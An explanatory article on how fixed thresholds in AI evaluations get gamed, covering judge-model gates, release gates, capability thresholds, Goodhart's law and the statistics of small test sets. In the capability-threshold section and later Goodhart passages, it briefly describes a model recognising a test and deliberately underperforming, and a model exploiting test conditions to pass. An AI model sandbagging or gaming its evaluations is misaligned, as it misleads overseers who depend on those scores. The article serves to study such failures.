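# Gaming of Fixed Evaluation Thresholds for AI Systems

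## What does a threshold on an AI evaluation decide?

An evaluation threshold is a fixed score that an AI system must reach, or stay under, before a particular action is allowed, such as sending an answer to a customer, selling a new version, or skipping an extra set of safeguards. Companies and regulators use thresholds to make decisions quickly and consistently. The problem, which predates AI, is that everyone with a stake in the decision has a reason to seek a passing score, and improving the system is often not the easiest way to get one. Gaming means raising the chance of passing without improving what the score is meant to measure.

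A bank might use a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions from the bank's own documents. The bank wants the answers to be accurate, but no employee can check each one while the customer waits, so a second language model scores every draft answer between 0 and 1. The customer sees the draft if it scores at least 0.8, and otherwise sees an apology and a phone number.

Accuracy is the **property** here, which is what people care about. The score is the **metric**, the measured number that stands in for the property. The **threshold** is 0.8, the fixed value of the metric at which the decision changes. The whole rule is a **gate**, which lets something through only if its metrics are on the right side of their thresholds.

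The second model in the example is a judge model, a language model that scores the outputs of an AI system. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the judge receives the question, the response and a written rubric, then returns some reasoning and a numerical score. Judge models are appealing because they can score very large sets of answers without human annotators.

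AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a gate like the bank's. Its manual page *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes two metrics, grounding (how closely a response keeps to a source document) and relevance (how well it addresses the question). If a customer sets both thresholds at 0.7, the service blocks any response that scores below 0.7 on either. The customer can choose any value from 0 to 0.99. A threshold of 1 is invalid because it would block everything.

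Neither metric measures accuracy itself. If the bank's document still lists last year's fee, an answer that repeats it is well grounded but wrong. A judge model's scores can also differ from accuracy, as *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) found with an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy. Human raters and a judge model, GPT-5.4, scored its answers from 0 to 2 on the same rubric. Their average scores for groundedness were close (1.632 from the humans, 1.667 from the judge), but for correctness the judge averaged 1.442 and the humans 1.240. They agreed only slightly on the correctness of individual answers, with agreement of 0.144 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human ratings are also a metric, though probably one closer to accuracy. The judge and the humans differed even though nobody was gaming the evaluation or under pressure to pass it.

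### Output gates, release gates and capability thresholds

The bank's rule is an **output gate**, which applies to each answer before a user sees it. A system can send a withheld answer to a human reviewer instead of showing the user an apology. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) tested a design that does this and acts at once on answers that score above the threshold. An output gate makes many small decisions, and one mistake usually results in one bad answer.

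A **release gate** applies to a whole system or version before deployment. The same bank might keep 500 test questions with known answers and release a new version of the assistant only if it gets 90% of them right. That decision covers every conversation the new version will have. A team that sees 88% can change something and run the test again before release.

A **capability threshold** is a level of dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, at which a developer has committed to add safeguards or stop. Several large developers have published such commitments, and some have since rewritten them. The bank's assistant has to score above the line to get through an output gate or a release gate, but under a capability threshold a developer avoids extra duties when its model scores below the line. Gaming a capability threshold therefore means getting a score that understates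 the model's ability. Testers who give a model few attempts, no tools and clumsy instructions will see less ability than a determined attacker could get out of it. A model that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms will also score too low.

Car emissions limits also reward a low reading, and Volkswagen's cheating is the best-known case of gaming in that direction. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a summer 2026 essay by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, describes how the company's engineers wrote software that detected when an emissions test was under way and changed how the car ran until the test ended.

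### False passes and false fails

A gate can go wrong in two ways. A **false pass** is a pass by something whose property falls short of the required level. A **false fail** is a rejection of something whose property meets it. Here are invented counts for 1,000 draft answers from the bank's assistant:

| | Accurate | Inaccurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8 or more: shown | 720 | 60 (false passes) | 780 |
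| Score below 0.8: withheld | 80 (false fails) | 140 | 220 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The 60 false passes make up 7.7% of the answers customers see, but 30% of the inaccurate drafts the gate is meant to catch. A higher threshold would reduce false passes, but it would also increase the number of customers, currently 80, who get an apology when a good answer was ready. Under a capability threshold, a false pass is a dangerous model that tested as harmless, and a false fail is a harmless model given safeguards it did not need.

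The gate itself produces only the right-hand column, which shows that 780 drafts passed and 220 did not. To fill in the other cells, somebody has to check answers against the truth, including the withheld ones, which customers never see and so can't complain about.

Alves and Vermeersch compared several ways of scoring answers from a small language model, each with the threshold at 0.5. Nearly all the answers were to reading-comprehension questions with known answers, and 80% were right. In one method, the model wrote down its own confidence along with its answer. The threshold then passed practically every right answer, but only 82% of the answers it passed were right, which implies that about 175 of every 200 wrong answers got through. Alves and Vermeersch also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state. With that score, 95% of the passed answers were right, but the threshold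 held back 24% of the right ones. Per 1,000 answers, that is roughly 30 false passes and 195 false fails.

The same threshold of 0.5 was therefore an effective filter on one metric but filtered out almost nothing on another. The self-reported scores were close on average to the true rate of correct answers, but they barely differed between right and wrong answers, so a threshold could do little to separate the two. Prompting the model to judge its answer in a separate step also let most of the wrong answers through. However, this was a 2-billion-parameter model judging its own answers, and a stronger, separate judge might well do better. The comparison is better evidence that a threshold means little apart from its metric than that judge models are bad in general.

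### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

One origin of the general idea is *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), by Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes. He presented a version of the paper in 1974. Campbell wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". People now call this Campbell's law.

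Campbell's law makes two claims, that the number loses its meaning and that the work it measures gets worse. The police example in Campbell (2011), a reprint of the original paper, illustrates both. Some American cities judged their police by the clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. They could also offer a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that some of these confessions were to burglaries the burglar had not committed. In a school experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. They argued that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

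Charles Goodhart reached a similar idea through his work on monetary policy. In *Whither Now?* (1997), he recalls that he and his colleagues at the Bank of England had found a stable relation between the amount of money people hold, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding to argue that it could drop its direct limits on lending and rely on interest rates instead. It published the new policy in 1971, and within a couple of years the relation had broken down for the broad measure of money that the Bank watched, though it held for a narrower one. Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the new policy itself, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering far better rates. Similar relations were failing in most developed countries, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure that the central bank had chosen as its main indicator.

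He turned that observation into a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the next year. According to the version quoted in *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999), an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". Steele illustrates this with wedding rings. Ring sales may predict births a year or so later, but if a government restricts ring sales to slow population growth, couples will marry and have children anyway.

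The sentence most people quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Goodhart's own footnote mentions neither targets nor scores. Strathern's sentence appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, and adapts a line Keith Hoskin wrote the year before. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, notes that she was writing about examination performance. Her example was a threshold, the 2.1, which is the second-highest class of British degree. The more everyone expects a 2.1, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student.

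Strathern's version is the easiest to remember and also the most absolute. Campbell's is a matter of degree, which fits AI gates better, because a score that decides a product launch is under more pressure than one that is only tracked internally. The law covers at least four processes, according to a blog post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2018). Gasser and his co-authors go further than Campbell and call the decay of AI benchmarks inevitable, arguing that evaluation results feed directly into what a model learns to optimise. That holds only where developers train on a score or use it to choose between versions, since otherwise the score doesn't change the model.

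### The cliff

The Texarkana contractors earned more for every point their pupils gained, so gaming does not need a threshold. A fixed threshold ties the reward to crossing a single score. If the threshold is 0.80, raising a draft answer's score from 0.79 to 0.80 moves it from withheld to shown, but raising it from 0.30 to 0.79 or from 0.80 to 0.99 has no effect on whether it is shown. The easiest way to pass more answers is therefore to find those just below the threshold and add a few hundredths to each score.

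Scores often change slightly for reasons unrelated to the answer. AWS offers its grounding check in two tiers and warns that the same response can score differently in each, so a bank that switched tiers could find that an answer it used to show is now blocked. On its news blog, AWS describes a response that its gate correctly blocked for scoring under 0.5 on relevance, because it gave monthly fees when the question was about transaction charges. But the gate would also block a response scoring 0.49 and show the customer one scoring 0.51, even though the two may be equally good.

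Campbell saw that if a programme admits people strictly by score, researchers can measure its effect by comparing those just above and just below the line, who are nearly alike. This works even if the score is unreliable, he pointed out, because the cut-off becomes a lottery as reliability falls towards zero. That randomness helps a researcher, but it is a problem when the cut-off is used as a gate, because measurement noise strongly affects which cases close to the line pass.

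Coarse scores make the drop steeper. The judge that Alves and Vermeersch tested gave only 13 distinct scores to 10,705 answers. Results change only when the threshold moves past one of those scores, and then every answer with that score switches between passing and failing.

### Gaming without intent, and honest improvement

Thresholds can be gamed unintentionally. Suppose the bank's team tries several sets of instructions for the assistant and keeps the one with the highest pass rate, which passes more often because it makes the assistant sound more confident. The team has gamed the threshold while trying to improve the product. Accidents in training can have the same effect. According to Gasser and colleagues, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that several standard benchmarks had inadvertently got into the training data. Models can also come to exploit test conditions without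 anyone instructing them to.

A rising score doesn't prove gaming either, because real improvement also raises scores. Two different changes could each raise the pass rate for the 1,000 drafts in the table from 78% to 83%, and the gate's report would be identical. If the surer tone lifts 50 of the 140 withheld inaccurate drafts over 0.8, the false passes rise from 60 to 110, and 13% of what customers see is wrong. If the team instead fixes the assistant so that those 50 drafts become accurate and pass, only 7% of what customers see is wrong. A low score under a capability threshold is just as ambiguous, because the developer may have kept dangerous material out of the training data or may only have tested the model badly.

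## How are threshold values chosen, and how much does one pass show?

The bank could set its threshold of 0.8 by working back from the number of wrong answers it can tolerate, or by weighing the harm of a wrong answer against that of a needless apology. It could also start from its assistant's current score, or copy a threshold that other teams use. These methods can give very different thresholds for the same system, and a lenient threshold lets poor systems pass even if no one games it.

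### Tolerable harm

If the assistant answers 100,000 questions a year and the bank can cope with 100 seriously wrong answers, the rate of such errors must stay at or below 0.1%. The hard part is agreeing on how many such errors the bank can cope with. The limit doesn't depend on how good the current assistant is, so it stays the same even if no available system meets it.

In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend limits of this kind for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using software tools. A new version must first replay known incidents without relapsing on the top-priority cases, and it must break no rules in policy tests. In the simulated stress tests that follow, its rate of catastrophic events must stay under a cap, for example 0.1%.

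### The cost of each error

A limit on harm takes no account of the good answers a gate withholds. The expected-cost rule from decision theory counts both errors. Let p be the probability that a draft is accurate given its score, A the cost of a false pass and B the cost of a false fail. Showing the draft costs (1 − p) × A on average, and withholding it costs p × B. The bank should therefore show the draft when

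p > A / (A + B)

If a wrong answer costs the bank four times as much as a needless apology, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. If it costs 19 times as much, the threshold is 0.95. A bank that picks 0.8 because it seems high enough has in effect accepted the four-to-one ratio.

The rule uses probabilities, but a judge model's score of 0.8 may not mean that 80% of drafts with that score are accurate. The share might be only 65%, so the bank has to check a sample of drafts to find the score at which 80% are accurate.

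A team can compare gates by counting the wrong answers each lets through and the right answers each withholds. Alves and Vermeersch's trained classifier let through about 145 fewer wrong answers per 1,000 than the self-reported confidence they tested, but withheld about 195 more right ones. The classifier is therefore the better gate if letting through a wrong answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as withholding a right one.

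The ratio depends on what the system is for. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the example of a hiring tool. One employer may want to miss as few strong candidates as possible, while another may care more about screening out weak ones.

### Current scores and convention

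Many teams have no estimate of either cost, but they know how their current system scores. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release process in which automated tests compare each new version with the latest baseline. Maiorano tried it on a support-ticket assistant with its key safety rules deliberately removed. The share of answers that complied with policy fell by more than 90 percentage points, so the process blocked that version.

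Comparing a system with a baseline is a good way to catch a sudden collapse, but it can't show that the baseline was good enough. The baseline can also drift. If a gate tolerates a two-point drop from the previous version, it could let through five such drops in a row, leaving the system ten points worse.

The last method is convention, and one of the most common conventions is that a model must pass every test. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculates how many good models this rule rejects. The calculation assumes 10 good models among 1,010 candidates and 20 tests, each of which wrongly passes a flawed model 30% of the time and wrongly fails a good one 5% of the time. If the tests err independently, requiring all 20 passes rejects 64% of the good models. Under the same assumptions, requiring only 15 keeps nearly all of them, and 99.6% of the accepted models are still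 good.

But similar tests often miss the same flaws. With a moderate correlation between the tests (0.3 in Pollanen's model), about 14% of cleared models are flawed even when a model must pass all 20 tests. A team can't estimate this correlation from scores alone, because it also needs to know which of the tested models were actually good. These results are calculated from assumed error rates, so they show how much the best threshold can vary but are little evidence of how often real teams choose the wrong one.

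Whichever method a team uses, it can spoil the result by choosing the threshold after seeing the scores. Komarla and Szymanski (2026), in *MERCI Cards*, tested a system that drafts statistical evidence about racial disparities in sentencing for defence lawyers in California. A judge model gave it an average of 0.92 across nine criteria, which would clear most thresholds. But it scored 0.74 for comparing statistical methods and 0.75 for stating the limits of the data, so it would have failed if the minimum for every criterion had been 0.80. Komarla and Szymanski had set no minimums beforehand, although their framework asks for them, and they decided to revise the system instead of releasing it.

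### Maiorano's release gate

One published gate combines several of these methods. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes four weeks of testing on a marketing-analytics assistant that its developers were using internally before launch. After each code change, the gate ran a bank of test questions and computed five metrics:

| Metric | Threshold | Basis for the threshold | Range over 38 runs |
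|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | at least 80% | Earlier runs scored 92–95% | 91.5–100% |
| Context kept across a conversation | at least 90% | Users notice lost context, and the component should score 100% | 100% |
| Safety | at least 95% | "Near-zero tolerance", with room for borderline queries | 96–100% |
| Evidence coverage (answers that cite a source where one is needed) | at least 80% | Earlier runs scored 88–95%, and users expect sources for four claims in five | 50–100% |
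| 95th-percentile latency (the time within which 95% of answers arrive) | under 15 seconds | Internal testers gave up on slower answers | 8.0–14.6 seconds |

The latency limit is based on observed harm, since people stopped waiting for responses. Maiorano set the thresholds for task success and evidence coverage below what the assistant already scored, to let development continue while blocking builds with serious faults. Because the task success threshold was 12 to 15 points below the assistant's score, the assistant could get noticeably worse and still pass. The safety threshold is the closest to a convention, and Maiorano suggests raising it to 99% for a medical assistant.

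The gate issues PROMOTE if a build meets all five thresholds. It issues ROLLBACK, an immediate rejection, if any metric falls below 70% of its threshold, which is 56% for evidence coverage and 66.5% for safety. Anything in between is a HOLD, and engineers decide what to do. A build that failed a third of its safety tests would therefore go to the engineers instead of being rejected automatically.

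Of the 38 runs, 36 ended in PROMOTE, 2 in ROLLBACK and none in HOLD. The two rollbacks were the first two runs, when evidence coverage was 50%. Every other metric passed in every run, so evidence coverage alone would have produced the same 38 decisions. The safety score was identical in every run that used the same number of test questions, which suggests that the builds failed the same few questions each time and that the score depended more on the question set than on the build.

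The gate passed 36 of 38 builds, which could mean that it was too lenient or that the builds were good. Maiorano reports that the full gate promoted no severe failures, whereas a version without evidence coverage would have promoted two. But those two are the builds that the full gate rejected, so the comparison can't show whether any of the 36 builds it passed were bad.

### The blind check

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. Maiorano ran such a check on 60 test cases, of which the gate's automatic checks had passed 40 and failed 20. Two people and a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reviewed the responses without seeing the gate's verdicts.

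The judge rejected 9 of the 40 cases that passed the gate. Some of the rejected answers were cut short, some described product features that didn't exist, and others gave a stock reply to a specific question or used the wrong language. The judge accepted 13 of the 20 cases that failed the gate. Its agreement with the gate was only slightly better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.13.

In Maiorano's view, the gate and the judge measure different failures. All 20 failed cases failed because the assistant took too long or sent the question to the wrong internal component. The judge received only the text of the answers, which shows neither fault. This explains the 13 acceptances well and is a good reason to use both kinds of check.

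The judge's nine rejections are more worrying, since an answer that invents a feature is a false pass whatever the gate was designed to catch. The published agreement figures imply that the two human reviewers rejected fewer of the 40 passed cases, six and four. If those shares held across all the test questions, a build with a task success score of 98% would score about 76% by the judge's standard and 83% or 88% by the reviewers'. Only the first is below the 80% threshold. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 40 cases, chosen to cover different types of question.

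Maiorano's study describes no case of gaming, where someone raises a score without improving the assistant. The team made the tests harder, expanding the question bank from 59 scenarios to 133. Task success fell slightly over the same period, which Maiorano takes as evidence that the team wasn't writing questions to suit the assistant. Maiorano acknowledges that the evidence metric could be gamed, because it checks for a citation but not whether the source supports the claim. Even so, the rise in that metric from 50% in the second run to 100% in the third may well have been a real repair.

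### A threshold that removed 3%

SkillCenter, a library of written instructions for AI agents, has an even more permissive gate. Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn research papers, software documentation and other sources into more than 114,000 of these instructions, which they call skills. GPT-5.2 scored each skill from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy and usefulness, and the gate required at least 3. This removed about 3% of the skills.

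The figure may be low partly because a language model screened out unsuitable sources before any skills were written. A better threshold would also have been hard to find, because GPT-5.2 gave 82.1% of the published skills exactly 4. A minimum of 4 would remove roughly another 14%, while a minimum of 5 would remove about 96%. Sha and colleagues call this bunching at 4 their most pressing quality problem. The scores haven't been checked against human ratings, so a pass shows only that one model didn't consider the skill clearly defective.

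### One attempt at 60 tests

A test can give the wrong verdict even with a perfect metric and a sensible threshold, because it covers only a sample of the situations a system will meet. Suppose the bank runs 60 safety tests and requires a score of 95%, which allows three failures. Sixty is realistic, since Maiorano used 60 cases per dataset in the support-ticket tests.

An assistant whose true pass rate is 90% will fail six tests on average, but it will do better on some sets of 60 than on others. If the tests are independent, its chance of failing three or fewer is

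Σ (k = 0 to 3) C(60, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(60 − k) ≈ 0.137

where C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tests fail. It therefore has about a 14% chance of passing. An assistant with a true rate of 97% meets the requirement comfortably, yet it has an 11% chance of failing four or more tests and missing the threshold. These are the odds for a single attempt, and a team that can try again has better ones.

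The 14% is the chance that a weak assistant passes, not the chance that an assistant that passed is weak. The second figure also depends on how many of the bank's candidates are weak. If half the candidate versions have a true rate of 90% and half 97%, about 13% of the versions that pass are weak. If nine in ten candidates are weak, 58% of those that pass are weak. Pollanen makes the same point with a more extreme pool of 100 flawed models for each good one. For 99% of the models released from that pool to be good, a good model must be about 10,000 times as likely to pass as a flawed one.

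### Confidence bounds

A confidence interval gives the range of true pass rates that are reasonably compatible with a score. The usual textbook formula takes the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 57 passes out of 60, it gives a range from 89.5% to 100.5%, and the upper end is impossible. If all 60 tests pass, it gives a range from 100% to 100%, which would mean that the assistant never fails, though 60 passes can't prove that.

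Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this formula is unsuitable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works better with small samples. For an assistant that scores 57 out of 60, or 95%, the Wilson interval runs from 86.3% to 98.3%, so its true rate could be below 90%.

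The bank can allow for this by requiring the lower bound to reach 95%, instead of the score itself. This is a form of guard band, a margin added to a threshold to allow for measurement error. Pollanen uses exact bounds to certify release gates, and when no test fails the formula is short. With 95% confidence, the true failure rate after N clean tests is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/N)

If an assistant passes all 60 tests, the lower bound on its pass rate is 95.1%, just above the threshold. With a single failure, the bound drops to about 92% and the assistant is rejected. A score of 57 out of 60, which passed under the original rule, now falls well short.

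| Rule | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 90% | At 95% | At 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 95%, 60 tests | 3 | 14% | 65% | 89% |
| Lower bound of at least 95%, 60 tests | 0 | 0.2% | 5% | 16% |
| Lower bound of at least 95%, 1,000 tests | 38 | almost 0 | 4% | 94% |

With 60 tests, the stricter rule almost never passes an assistant with a true rate of 90%, but 84% of the time it also rejects the assistant with a true rate of 97%. The bank can avoid most of these wrong rejections only by running many more tests. For the 0.1% limit on serious errors, the same formula requires 2,995 tests with no failures.

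The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of reading tests with several questions about one passage, where a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Similarly, sixty safety tests that use ten variations on each of six attacks would leave more uncertainty than sixty unrelated attacks.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions but not on the wider set. The bank cares about the wider set, because its customers won't be asking the 60 questions in its test.

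A larger test reduces the uncertainty in a score but doesn't change what the metric counts. If Maiorano's assistant had been tested on 10,000 questions, the team would have known its task success score very precisely, but answers describing features that don't exist could still have counted as successes.

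## Why can a score pass while the property it stands for stays the same?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) begins with a simple model of threshold selection. A regulator cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M, so it admits every case in which M is at least c. For the bank, the cases are draft answers, G is their accuracy, M is the judge model's score and c is 0.8. The paper calls the four processes behind Goodhart's law regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Selection by the threshold alone can produce regressional and extremal effects. Causal effects begin when the regulator changes the system to raise the score, and adversarial effects involve someone else with their own aims.

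### Overrated answers

A draft can score above 0.8 because it is good or because the judge overrated it. The drafts that pass therefore include a disproportionate number of overrated ones, even if nobody tried to influence the score. This is regressional Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable with any inexact metric.

The size of the effect depends on how closely the score follows accuracy. Suppose that accuracy is a matter of degree, and express both accuracy and the score in standard deviations from their averages. If the two are jointly normal with correlation r, then

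G = r × M + e

where e is random noise that averages zero whatever the score. The noise still averages zero among the drafts that pass, so their average accuracy is r times their average score. The average score of drafts above c is φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c)), where φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at c and 1 − Φ(c) is the share of drafts that score above c. Therefore

average G of passing drafts = r × φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c))

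For c = 2, the height of the curve is 0.0540 and the share above c is 0.0228, so passing drafts average 0.0540/0.0228 = 2.37 on the score. If r is 0.7, they average 1.66 on accuracy, and if the bank needs at least 2, about two-thirds of them are false passes.

| Threshold c | Share passing | Average score of passing drafts | Average accuracy of passing drafts | Correlation of score and accuracy among passing drafts |
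|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.53 | 1.07 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.37 | 1.66 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 3.28 | 2.30 | 0.25 |

A higher threshold still gives the bank more accurate answers, but the gap between score and accuracy widens. The score also becomes a worse guide to which of the passing drafts are best. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this pattern benign because the goal keeps rising even as its correlation with the metric approaches zero. The paper proves that the pattern also occurs when the errors are correlated with the goal, provided both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the errors.

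### Rare, very large errors

Raising the threshold can lower average accuracy if the judge occasionally makes very large mistakes. Suppose a flaw in the judge gives a top score to one draft in 1,000, regardless of accuracy. Raising the threshold then removes good drafts but none of these overrated ones. At a threshold of 2, the overrated drafts are 4% of those that pass, and average accuracy is 1.59, compared with 1.66 without the flaw. At a threshold of 3, they are 43% of passes, and average accuracy is 1.32. At a threshold of 4, they are 97% of passes, and average accuracy is 0.09, hardly better than that of unfiltered drafts.

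In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a score can rise without any improvement in the property it stands for when the score's errors are heavy-tailed. Heavy-tailed errors take extreme values far more often than normally distributed ones. The authors mainly study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to produce answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. They use "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases in which the score can climb without limit while the answers become no better than before training.

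They also analyse a plain threshold on the score. If the errors are independent of the property and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average property of passing cases approaches the overall average as the threshold rises without limit. An extreme score is then much more likely to come from a huge error than from an exceptionally good answer. If the errors have a light enough tail and the property has no upper limit, the average property of passing cases instead rises without limit.

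Optimising a metric can also harm the goal it stands for. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the metric doesn't help the goal, from a strong one, under which it harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong law in which the largest errors tend to fall on the worst cases. As the threshold rises, the average value of the goal among passing cases falls towards its minimum. A judge that mistook invented detail for thoroughness could produce this effect, because the answers with the most invented detail would get the highest scores.

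It isn't clear how often AI judges make such errors. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of text sequences to test two open-source reward models, and most of the score distributions looked light-tailed. But their reassuring result assumes that errors are independent of quality, and they doubt this is true of real errors. The theorems also describe thresholds that keep rising, whereas the bank's gate passes 78% of drafts, so the extreme tail has little effect on it. The tail would matter much more for a gate that passes one draft in 1,000. Scores capped at 1 can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, but a flaw that gives full marks to a few bad answers would have a similar effect.

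Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers cannot know in advance when further optimisation will become harmful, because nobody can write down human preferences as a formula. This is a serious problem for a general-purpose assistant, but less so for the bank, whose staff can check a sample of the highest-scoring answers against the fee schedule to see whether accuracy drops.

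### When the old relationship breaks

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those on which the team checked the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. The bank might find that ordinary drafts are more accurate when they quote more of the source document, and so choose a judge that gives higher scores for quotation. The highest scores would then go to drafts that are almost all quotation and may never answer the customer's question. The judge's scores tracked accuracy in the range that the bank tested, but a gate with a high threshold selects drafts from outside that range.

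Causal Goodhart begins with an intervention. Suppose the bank's assistant answers firmly when it finds the right passage and hedges when it doesn't. A judge that rewards firm answers can then pick out the accurate ones fairly well. If the team instructs the assistant always to sound firm, every score goes up, but tone no longer depends on accuracy, so the score no longer helps identify accurate answers. The surer tone in the earlier example caused the same problem. The team could also raise scores more directly by rewriting the judge's rubric to give every draft another 0.05, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation.

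Even a real improvement can weaken a metric in this way. If the bank upgrades its document search, nearly all drafts may become more accurate and better grounded. Before the upgrade, differences in search quality made some drafts both more accurate and higher-scoring than others. Once those differences are gone, a larger share of the variation in scores is noise. Customers get better answers, but the threshold is worse at separating good drafts from bad ones.

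In adversarial Goodhart, another party exploits the gate. An outside company might run the assistant and receive a fee for every answer shown. If it discovers that the words "according to the bank's published terms" raise the judge's score, it has a reason to add them to every draft. Manheim and Garrabrant classify such responses to incentives as cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

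The other party doesn't have to be paid for passing. A product manager who wants customers to hear about a savings account could word the source documents so that answers mentioning it score well for relevance. The gate would then select for the manager's aim as well as the bank's. The other party can also be the model itself, if its training rewards passing.

### Effort on either side of the line

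An extra point of accuracy raises the chance of passing a fixed threshold most when a system is already close to it. The bank's release gate, for example, requires 90% on 500 test questions. If the questions are independent, a version with a true accuracy of 89% has about a 26% chance of passing, and a version at 90% has about a 54% chance. Going from 89% to 90% roughly doubles the chance of release, whereas going from 80% to 81%, or from 95% to 96%, has practically no effect on it.

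A team whose assistant gets 440 questions right therefore needs any ten more correct answers to pass. Correcting ten answers about branch opening hours is enough, even if the assistant still gives wrong answers about overdraft fees that cost customers money. A team at 95% doesn't need to fix the overdraft answers to pass the gate either. A team at 80% with a week left would need to gain ten points, which makes a shortcut more tempting than a modest improvement that still ends in rejection.

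Economists have studied the same incentives in pay. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Near the end of the month, a salesperson who is still far short of the target, or who has already reached it, may hold back sales to get a head start on the next month's bonus. A fixed commission on each sale removes this motive because the next sale is worth the same regardless of earlier sales.

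Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, derive the advantage of such linear schemes mathematically. They attribute it partly to the many options people have for exploiting complicated, nonlinear pay rules. A threshold is highly nonlinear, but a release gate can't simply be made linear like a sales commission, because the bank must either release a version or not.

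### Work that the metric misses

The fee-per-sale scheme may lead the salesperson to neglect everything except sales. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this problem with one person who divides effort between several tasks. One example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and time spent on either takes some time away from the other.

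If the test measures basic skills perfectly and nothing measures the rest, the best reward for basic skills is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured skills. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂, derived from the teacher's costs of effort, is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If unmeasured work is worth twice as much as measured work, and each extra hour on test material displaces half an hour of unmeasured work, the best reward is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The school should pay nothing for test scores, even though the test is perfectly accurate.

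The ratio can also be negative. If preparing pupils for the test makes it easier to teach them to think, a reward for test scores helps with both, and the school should increase that reward. The case for rewarding a metric therefore depends on what else the work involves as well as on how accurate the metric is.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove an extreme version for a building contractor. A homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care the contractor takes. If the job is worthless without that care, the best contract that is linear in the measured work pays a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality. With any bonus, the contractor puts all the effort into finishing on time. Under a fixed fee, a contractor who is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus will divide it as the homeowner asks. The result depends on that willingness, which is plausible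 for a builder with some pride in the job.

Holmström extends the argument to effort that only improves the number. The American bank Wells Fargo measured its branch managers daily against sales goals. As it tightened the goals, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts counted towards the goals but earned the bank only about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties when the scheme came to light.

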